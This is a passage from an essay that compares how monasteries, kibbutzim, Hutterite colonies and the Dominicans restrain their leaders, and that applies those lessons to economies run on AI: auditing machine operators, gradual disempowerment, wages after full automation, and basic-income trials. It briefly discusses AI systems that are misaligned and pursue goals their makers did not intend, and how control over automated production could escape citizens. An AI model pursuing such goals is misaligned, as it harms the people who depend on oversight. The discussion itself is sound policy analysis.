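In *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (2014), Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues examined whether some kinds of visitation work better than others. They sent questionnaires to 216 religious communities of men in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in late 2009 and early 2010, and received 96 usable replies. The communities included Jesuits, Franciscans and Dominicans as well as Benedictines. Their leaders separately rated how important visitations were for checking finances and for checking the rules and spiritual life.

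In the spring of 2010, many people in Germany first learned of sexual abuse in Catholic institutions. Using press reports, the researchers found that about 14 per cent of the 96 communities had been involved, excluding cases with a lone offender. When they added communities whose leaders had reported a serious breach of the rules, such as broken vows or wasted assets, the figure rose to 25 per cent.

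Communities whose visitors concentrated on rules and spiritual life had much less trouble of either kind than those whose visitors concentrated on money. Their odds of trouble were about 0.12 times as high after adjustment for the type of order, size, country, youth work and other differences. For a community that would otherwise have had a 25 per cent chance of trouble, this would correspond to a chance of about 4 per cent. The estimate is very rough because there were so few communities, and the data are compatible with anything from 1 to 16 per cent. Communities whose visitors also tried to encourage and support the members had less trouble too. Longer gaps between visits went with more abuse cases but not with more trouble overall, and the results for abuse alone are weak because they rest on so few cases.

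The evidence does not show that the right questions prevented abuse, because many of the cases that became public in 2010 were decades old, whereas the leaders had described their current visitations. Inauen and colleagues also acknowledge that victims may be less willing to accuse a close-knit community they still feel loyal to. Abuse happened even though all these orders had visitations. Visitors from the same order know what to look for, but they also share its interest in avoiding a scandal. Inauen and colleagues think strong group loyalty may have encouraged members to conceal what they knew.

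### Managers who step down

Kibbutzim relied on short terms of office, rather than inspectors, to restrain farm and factory managers. Managers had little time to build up a following, and a manager who treated workers badly might soon be working under one of them.

Leviatan tested whether rotating managers made kibbutz businesses less efficient in *Organizational Effects of Managerial Turnover in Kibbutz Production Branches* (1978). He collected questionnaires from all the workers in 33 farm branches and 27 factories. Branches that rotated their managers were at least as effective as those that did not, and their workers were more involved, more creative and better informed. There were also more potential managers than jobs for them. This is good evidence that a small business can change its manager often without harm. It is weaker evidence that rotation caused the benefits, because a branch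 with many capable workers can rotate managers more easily and would probably do well anyway.

Shapira objects to rotation more for its effect on power than on efficiency. He argues that it removed good local managers just when they had earned enough trust to take on a difficult problem. Their inexperienced successors depended on veterans who were out of office, or on the federation heads. Both he and Leviatan could be right, since a cowshed can run smoothly under a manager who has no influence on the movement's policy.

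Shapira proposes that leaders of large cooperatives be allowed up to four terms of four years, but need a larger share of the vote each time they stay on. A third term would require two thirds of the vote and a fourth 88 per cent. This would give a popular leader time to finish a long project while still guaranteeing that the leader eventually left office. It would also let one voter in eight block a fourth term, and a leader with many posts to hand out might win 88 per cent through patronage. The limit would have helped only if it had applied to leaders of the federations as well as to managers within each kibbutz.

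### Choosing by vote and lot

Hutterites elect their farm managers but choose preachers partly by chance. *Lot*, an article by the Mennonite historian Harold Bender in the encyclopedia GAMEO, describes how related Anabaptist churches do this. The congregation votes, and every man who receives a minimum number of votes becomes a candidate. The minimum was once often a single vote, and among the Amish it is typically three, according to Elizabethtown College. The bishop hides a slip of paper with a Bible verse in one of several hymnbooks, and each candidate picks a book. The man who finds the slip becomes the preacher, and members believe God chose him.

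If five candidates enter the draw, each has a 20 per cent chance, whether he received five votes or fifty. A man with enough votes to enter gains nothing by campaigning for more, and a faction cannot be sure that its favourite will be chosen. The congregation can still keep out anyone with very little support. But if one candidate is obviously the best, he has an 80 per cent chance of losing.

The lot does less to restrain a preacher once he is in office. GAMEO notes that it gives him considerable prestige and authority, since he owes his position to God rather than to the voters. Hutterite preachers also normally serve for life. But they work with a council of five to seven men, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hutterites*, and answer to the ministers of other colonies.

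Each of the three Hutterite branches also elects a head elder, or bishop. Jacob Kleinsasser, bishop of the Schmiedeleut, became so divisive that the branch split in 1992. Many colonies left him, but he remained bishop of the rest until he died in 2017. Polka Dot Press' *New Bishop for Schmiedeleut 1Hutterites* (2017) calls his time as bishop the most divisive in the Hutterites' 500 years. Colonies could leave a bishop they no longer trusted, but they had no accepted way to replace him.

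Lakeside Colony, a Hutterite colony in Manitoba, expelled Daniel Hofer and several others after a quarrel over who had the right to make a patented hog feeder, then went to court to force them to leave. Longhofer, in *Things in Common*, quotes the trial judge's doubt that one colony should take money from another over a patent. The judge nevertheless ruled for the colony. The Supreme Court of Canada (1992) reversed the ruling because the colony had not given Hofer proper notice or a fair chance to answer before it expelled him. The colony's own articles and the ordinary rules of a fair hearing bound its leaders, but a court outside the church's control had to enforce them.

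### The Dominicans' constitutions

The Dominicans, an order of preaching friars founded in 1216, wrote down more of their rules for governing than the Benedictines did. The friars of each priory elect a prior, who now serves three years. Priors and elected delegates choose the head of the province, and representatives of the provinces elect the master of the whole order. The master once served for life and now serves nine years. From the order's early years, its central assembly, the general chapter, could correct or depose the master.

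The general chapter can change the constitutions only if three chapters in a row approve. Heads of provinces sit in some of these chapters and delegates elected by the friars in others, so neither group can rewrite the law without the other. In the thirteenth century, when chapters met every year, a change took at least two years. They now meet every three years, so it takes at least six. A master who wanted to abolish his own term limit would have to persuade three assemblies, and two thirds of his term would be over by the time the last one voted.

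The Dominicans have kept a single master for most of their eight centuries, while the Franciscans, who began at about the same time, split into several orders. The Dominican constitutions may partly explain this, but the Franciscans quarrelled mainly over how poor they ought to be, which troubled the Dominicans less. Rules such as the friars' right to elect their prior also did little for people outside the order, including those tried by the medieval Church's inquisitors, many of whom were Dominicans.

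### Votes, visitors and a text

The communities that restrained their leaders best gave members a vote, let people from other houses of the same order inspect the community, and had written rules that no leader could change alone. Oneida and Rajneeshpuram had none of these safeguards. Commendatory abbeys still had the Rule and often had visitors, but their monks had lost the vote, and many of these houses did badly. Their record and the figures from Engelberg both suggest that the vote matters a great deal. The kibbutzim had votes and by-laws, but nobody effectively inspected the heads of the federations.

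It is harder to tell how much each safeguard contributes, because no community seems to have changed one while keeping everything else the same. The monks and friars also shared a faith in which leaders would answer to God for how they governed. A leader who believed that might have behaved reasonably well under worse rules.

The safeguards also depended on one another. Members who had a vote but no inspector might know nothing about how their leader used the money, and inspectors would have had little to judge him by without written rules. Written rules were not much use on their own either, as the cash payments at Westminster Abbey show.

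### Who would inspect the people who run the machines?

*Monastic Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) presents the abbeys as a model for public institutions. The German newspaper FAZ (2008) was more sceptical about companies, and doubted that a global firm could ever be as close-knit as a Benedictine monastery. An inspection system does not need quite that much closeness. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that sends teams, including staff from other plants, to inspect each plant and grade it confidentially. The operators had good reason to be strict, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all. A government regulator could also shut a plant down.

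If several companies ran AI-driven production, they could inspect one another in a similar way. Their inspectors would understand the work but might go easy on a company that would soon be inspecting theirs. If one company or ministry ran everything, it would have no domestic peer to inspect it. Its counterpart in another country could send inspectors, but few governments would let a rival look closely at the machines that fed their people. A public audit office would be more acceptable, but many of the best experts it could hire would have worked for the organization they were inspecting or would hope to work there later.

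Inspectors also need people to talk to. The visitors who inspect a monastery learn about its abbot mainly from the monks, who see him every day, and can interview the whole community in a week. A largely automated industry might have very few staff, all of them chosen by the people in charge. Inspectors would then depend on the machines' records, which those people might be able to alter. The inspectors could use an AI system to search for signs of tampering, but they would have to be sure that nobody under inspection controlled it.

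Monks watch their abbot carefully partly because they expect to spend their lives in his monastery. Most citizens also stay in one country for life, and if they lived on the output of its machines, they would have just as much reason to care who ran the machines. But they would not eat with those people every day, and each vote would matter much less. If all the other voters decided by tossing a coin, one monk's vote would settle an election in an abbey of about forty roughly one time in eight. In a country with seven million voters, one vote would settle it about one time in 3,300, and much less often if the election was not so close. A citizen would therefore have little reason to spend evenings reading audit reports.

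A country could give a few people stronger reasons to pay attention. It might choose several hundred citizens by lot, from among those willing to serve, to spend some years overseeing whoever ran the machines. They would have time to learn how the system worked, and each vote could affect the result. As with Hutterite preachers, nobody could get a place on the panel by campaigning. But the members would need the right to see records and dismiss people, and written rules that the managers could not change. When the members' terms ended, the managers might still be there, with more experience than any of the new members.

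## From small communities to whole societies run on AI

A panel of several hundred citizens would be about the size of a large kibbutz, so its members could get to know one another, but not the millions of people they acted for. A country that lived on AI and robots would also differ from the kibbutzim, abbeys and colonies because those communities had a larger society around them that supplied what they lacked, and their leaders usually needed the members' work.

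### What works among strangers

Hutterites split a colony at about 150 people, while the average kibbutz had about 440 members, so communal life has no single size limit. Most of the 11,175 pairs of people in a colony of 150 know each other well, but nearly all of the roughly 50 trillion pairs in a country of ten million are strangers.

Some communal practices work only when people know one another, because they rely on information that nobody writes down. Kibbutz members knew who had missed the orange picking, and monks knew which candidate for abbot had a bad temper. Other practices, such as meters, lotteries and written rules, work equally well among strangers.

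AI might let a large society do some of what neighbours once did. A system that could read medical records might judge who needs a ground-floor flat at least as well as a housing committee, and it would not favour friends. It could also watch people far more closely than anyone on a kibbutz did. But kibbutz members could all watch one another, and the work organiser ate in the same dining hall as the people he gave the worst jobs, while citizens would not be able to watch a ministry that monitored them through cameras.

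### Federations and orders

The kibbutz federations show which practices can extend beyond a single community. Bowes describes established kibbutzim sending advice and labour to struggling ones nearby. From the 1950s, kibbutzim of different federations also shared farm machinery, repair shops and cultural centres. They guaranteed one another's loans until the debt crisis. Mutual insurance therefore worked for a time among more than 100,000 people, most of whom had never met.

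Control over leaders did not extend as well beyond the single kibbutz. The federations took 6 per cent of kibbutz members to work for them, or about 26 people from a kibbutz of 440. Bowes calls them effectively full-time party workers. Members at home could see whether a milker turned up, but not what someone did all week in a federation office in Tel Aviv.

Representation through layers of councils can also let a minority decide. Suppose a country of 3.4 million people divides into groups of 150. Each group sends a delegate to a district council of 150, and each district council sends one to a national council of 150. Everyone could know their own delegate personally. But a proposal needs only 76 of 150 votes at each of the three levels, so it could pass with the support of about 13 per cent of the people, (76/150)³, if they lived in the right places. District councils would also choose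 the members of the national council, so ordinary people could not vote them out directly. National elections avoid both problems, but then people have to choose between candidates they have never met.

Rost and colleagues think that outside supervision helped Benedictine abbeys partly because it left each one its autonomy. An abbey had its own land and could feed itself if it fell out with its congregation. A kibbutz could also feed itself if it quarrelled with its federation. A neighbourhood that received everything from a national system of machines would have no way to provide for itself in a similar dispute. It would be safer with some machines and a power supply of its own, even if that cost more.

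### What the communities got from outside

The kibbutzim also depended on the state, which gave them more than land and cheap loans. After 1948 Israel had to feed a great many immigrants, and its neighbours had closed their borders to trade. The government therefore sponsored efficient farming, which suited the kibbutzim because they were already the most mechanised farms in the country. When farmers produced too much in the late 1950s, official quotas seem to have favoured long-established producers, kibbutzim in particular. The army provided defence and set up a unit, Nahal, whose recruits spent part of their service working on kibbutzim.

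The state supported the kibbutzim because it needed food and wanted settlements along the borders that could defend themselves. Support shrank once other farmers had caught up and the government had other priorities, and after 1977 Likud cut the subsidies. Likud might have done so anyway, since it was the kibbutzim's political opponent. Still, the kibbutzim got the most help when the state most needed what they produced.

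Monasteries depended on rulers even more. Kings and popes confirmed their property and privileges, and later rulers took the property away. Rost and colleagues point out that rulers closed monasteries regardless of how well the monks managed them, so good internal rules did not protect them.

A whole country can get much less help from outside than a small community can. In 1990 about one Israeli in forty lived on a kibbutz, so forgiving 1,000 shekels of debt for each resident would have cost each of the other Israelis less than 30 shekels. If a whole country's machines failed, almost everyone would need help at once and hardly anyone in the country could give it. The country could still look to other countries for loans, trade and examples of other ways to live. But many countries would import their chips and robots, which would give the suppliers some of the power that kings had over abbeys.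 If a single system ran the whole world, there would be no other society to borrow from, trade with or learn from.

A whole country would also have no outside courts. The Supreme Court of Canada could protect Daniel Hofer from his Hutterite colony because the colony did not appoint the judges. The only substitute within a country is to keep courts, local governments and auditors independent of whoever runs the machines, with budgets those people cannot cut.

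### What members could withhold

Members who did the work could stop doing it, or leave. Suppose a society produces *Y* a year and machines can produce a share *m* of that without any human help. If everyone stops working, the people in charge lose at most

(1 − *m*) × *Y*

They would have no good reason to concede more than this to end the strike. If *Y* is 1,000 billion shekels, a general strike threatens all of it when machines can produce nothing alone, but only 50 billion when machines can produce 95 per cent of it.

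The formula holds only if the machines keep running. If the last 5 per cent includes looking after the power stations, a few thousand technicians could stop the machines, much as the lay brothers at Margam could starve the monks. Automation might therefore concentrate workers' bargaining power in a small group before eliminating it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 for what might follow. They argued that people could lose their influence step by step, rather than in the sudden takeover that most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe had imagined. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because machines would become the more competitive choice for work, decisions, art and even companionship. Economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on them. Each loss of influence could make the next more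 likely, since companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to change the laws.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of societies run on AI and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while the machines still needed people to maintain them, those people would keep their bargaining power.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out the political side of the argument in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can affect whether leaders stay in power. A government that wants more tax revenue has reason to build schools, and a company that needs programmers has to pay them well. In their view, leaders have had to bargain with citizens because they needed citizens for both the economy and the army. AI that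 replaced both workers and soldiers would remove much of that need.

### Oil states

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison between communes and an economy run on AI. Drago and Laine compare such an economy with countries that depend on income from oil or minerals, whose governments need little from their citizens. They cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals but where 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

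But Drago and Laine's own examples show that outcomes vary widely among resource-rich autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine accept the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's explanation that credible threats of revolt push some autocrats into building a welfare state, but they doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

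Norway avoided the problem in a different way, because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Its public fund now holds over 300,000 dollars for each inhabitant. Political scientists also disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic.

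The absentee abbots of France lived on rents and had little reason to care how many monks an abbey held, as Drago and Laine would expect. Old kibbutz members are a counterexample. By the 1990s many could no longer do much useful work, but they could vote on the pay reform, and the renewing kibbutzim kept supporting them from a levy. But the people who paid the levy were often their own children, and would one day be old themselves. Owners of machines might feel no such tie to the people who depended on them.

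### Would votes be enough?

Pensioners in rich democracies are in a similar position to those old kibbutz members. They do little paid work, but governments are careful not to upset them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, relies on this sort of power. It acknowledges that these corporations might come to control much of the economy, but argues that humans would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It says governments could also redistribute the gains, perhaps mainly to people who had lost their jobs, and adds that without any change, the returns from automation may well go to a few AI companies.

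*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power may pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials once citizens' labour loses its value. But it sees little reason to expect those people to lose power too, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. That would be little comfort to everyone else, since human leaders can also abuse their power, as Rajneeshpuram's did.

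A vote takes effect only if somebody carries out the result. Officials, soldiers and police have always been people, and a ruler who ignored an election had to persuade enough of them to go along. If machines did those jobs, the effect of a vote would depend on whose orders they followed. Labour and votes may therefore be harder to separate than these replies suggest. The monks of Engelberg could expect the people of their valley, their bishop and their order to recognise an abbot they had elected. An automated state would need something equivalent to ensure that its machines followed the orders of whoever won an election.

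### Wages after full automation

People might also keep some bargaining power if others still wanted to pay them for their work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy production, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, which need not. He concludes that machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them, and that some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

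Nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so computing costs put a ceiling on wages. In a simplified version of the model, *L* people each do work that would otherwise take *h* units of computing power, the machines have *Q* units in all, and each unit produces *A* a year. Then

output = *A* × (*Q* + *hL*)

Each person earns *A* × *h*, no matter how large *Q* becomes. In this table, there are ten million people, *h* is 1, and *A* is 100,000 shekels.

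| Machines' computing power (units) | Output (billion shekels) | Annual wage (shekels) | Labour's share of income | Output lost if half the people stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,000 | 100,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 90 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 990 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

In Restrepo's example, wages do not fall, but workers matter less and less to production. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the world he describes "we would not be missed". So people could earn a decent wage and still have almost no power from striking.

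Restrepo also argues that wages as a whole would end up no lower than before AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. Hutterite colonies do something similar when they reject television, though they use tractors. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Otherwise, the zone would have to compete with the automated economy for land and energy. He replies that wages and rents together would still rise. That would help a Hutterite colony, which owns its fields, but not a tenant in a city.

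Other economists disagree about whether labour would keep a significant share of income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell published with Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025, makes one of the strongest cases that it would not. Until now, extra machines have raised wages because somebody had to use them. Once robots can use the tools too, extra machines no longer raise wages, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns capital. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. Trammell suggests that it could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

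In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects labour's share of income to fall but remain substantial, because as people get richer they spend more on things whose value depends on who provides them, such as teaching, care and live performance. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of an AI-generated print by 21 per cent. This is good evidence that some buyers care who made a thing, but little evidence of how many people could earn a living that way.

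Medieval monks lived partly by work of this kind. Nobles gave them land in return for prayers, which they wanted only from holy men. The arrangement supported abbeys for centuries, but it did not protect the English ones when Henry VIII wanted their land. Drago and Laine also object that although parents may well prefer human teachers, someone still has to pay for the school. If most people have no income from capital, only the rich can hire anyone.

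Average wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share in the United States fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower it again but raise average wages. That estimate is for an economy that still needs most of its workers, so it does not settle what would happen in one that needs hardly any. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes from the simplest models that wages would rise after full automation, because people could still gain by trading with machines, but says they might also fall to zero.

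### Cash in Alaska, Illinois and Texas

No country has given all its people enough to live on without work, but there is good evidence on smaller payments. In the 1970s Alaska's legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly 900 million dollars, and voters responded by setting up a permanent fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid a yearly dividend to every adult and child who has lived in the state for at least twelve months, with a few exceptions such as some prisoners. The dividend was 331 dollars in 1984 and 2,072 dollars in 2015.

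Everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so the state has no group without it to use as a comparison. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) instead compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no detectable effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent. They calculate that a payment of this size might reduce employment by 1.7 points if its only effect were to make people richer. They think Alaskans also spent the money locally, which created jobs and offset the loss.

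The dividend may be too small to make anyone give up a job, since an average family receives about 3,900 dollars a year. Jones and Marinescu reply that it is worth about 119,000 dollars over a lifetime. A more serious limit for a society run on AI is that the offsetting jobs existed because Alaskan shops and restaurants needed staff. If robots did that work, the same spending would create few jobs.

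The OpenResearch trial tested a much larger payment. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Illinois and Texas. A randomly chosen 1,000 received 1,000 dollars a month for three years, and the others received 50 dollars a month. The larger payment equalled about 40 per cent of the average participant's household income. OpenAI provided 24 million of the almost 40 million dollars in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, and the project grew out of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's belief that AI might make some form of basic income necessary.

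According to figures revised in January 2026, the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points. Participants worked one to two hours less a week, and their income apart from the payments was about 1,800 dollars a year lower than the control group's. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The payments had no significant effect on degrees, although the estimates were generally larger for younger participants. Participants felt better in the first year, but by the second they were no happier than the control group.

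Most people evidently kept working even when they received some money without having to work for it. Other trials suggest the same, though most are small. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials in the United States, only four of which paid 500 people or more.

These studies cannot show what people would do in a society that didn't need their work. Participants could keep whatever they earned on top of the payment, whereas kibbutz members kept almost none of their earnings. The OpenResearch participants knew that the money would stop after three years, so giving up a career would have been risky. Their friends and the people whose opinion they cared about also still had jobs. The studies don't test whether people who live on such payments can defend the payments either, because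 Alaskans and the participants in Illinois and Texas were still workers and taxpayers.

### Ways of sharing the income from AI

Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute the gains through a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. A cash dividend is the simplest version, and Alaska has paid one for decades. But it also has the Harmonists' problem with newcomers, which Alaska limits by making people wait a year. A dividend is also easy to cut. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to the payment. Alaskans might have found the cut harder to accept if they had been living on the money.

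A public fund that owns shares in many companies gives people a more solid claim than a yearly budget does. It would have to be enormous, because at a return of 3 per cent even Norway's 300,000 dollars per person would yield only about 9,000 dollars a year. It would also put much common property in the hands of a few managers, as the Harmony Society did with its trustees, so it would need inspectors and rules that no manager can change alone. Norway's fund invests abroad, which protects Norwegians if their own economy fails, but this protection isn't possible for the world as a whole.

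Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might instead receive a share of an AI model's computing power, to use, sell or give away. In Restrepo's model, people's income would depend heavily on how the law defines the share. One unit of computing power earns its owner 100,000 shekels a year in every row of the table, even as the economy grows fiftyfold, while the income from a fixed percentage of all computing power grows with the economy. It also matters whether people may sell the share itself or only each year's use of it. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the property. The kibbutzim kept their property together for decades partly because their by-laws did not let members divide it.

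Trammell thinks that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, and that the tax would have to be global. The brain drain from the kibbutzim supports the claim that it would have to be global, since capital moves more easily than engineers do. But governments would have to agree on a global tax, and each could attract owners of capital by staying out.

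All these proposals pay people whether or not anyone needs their work. Drago and Laine would also try to keep people useful by developing AI that helps them work instead of replacing them. The Hutterites also kept people useful when better tractors left them short of work, by making things that outsiders still bought. A country could do the same only while a person working with AI did better than AI alone. That was true in chess for some years after computers overtook the best players, but a human partner now adds little or nothing.
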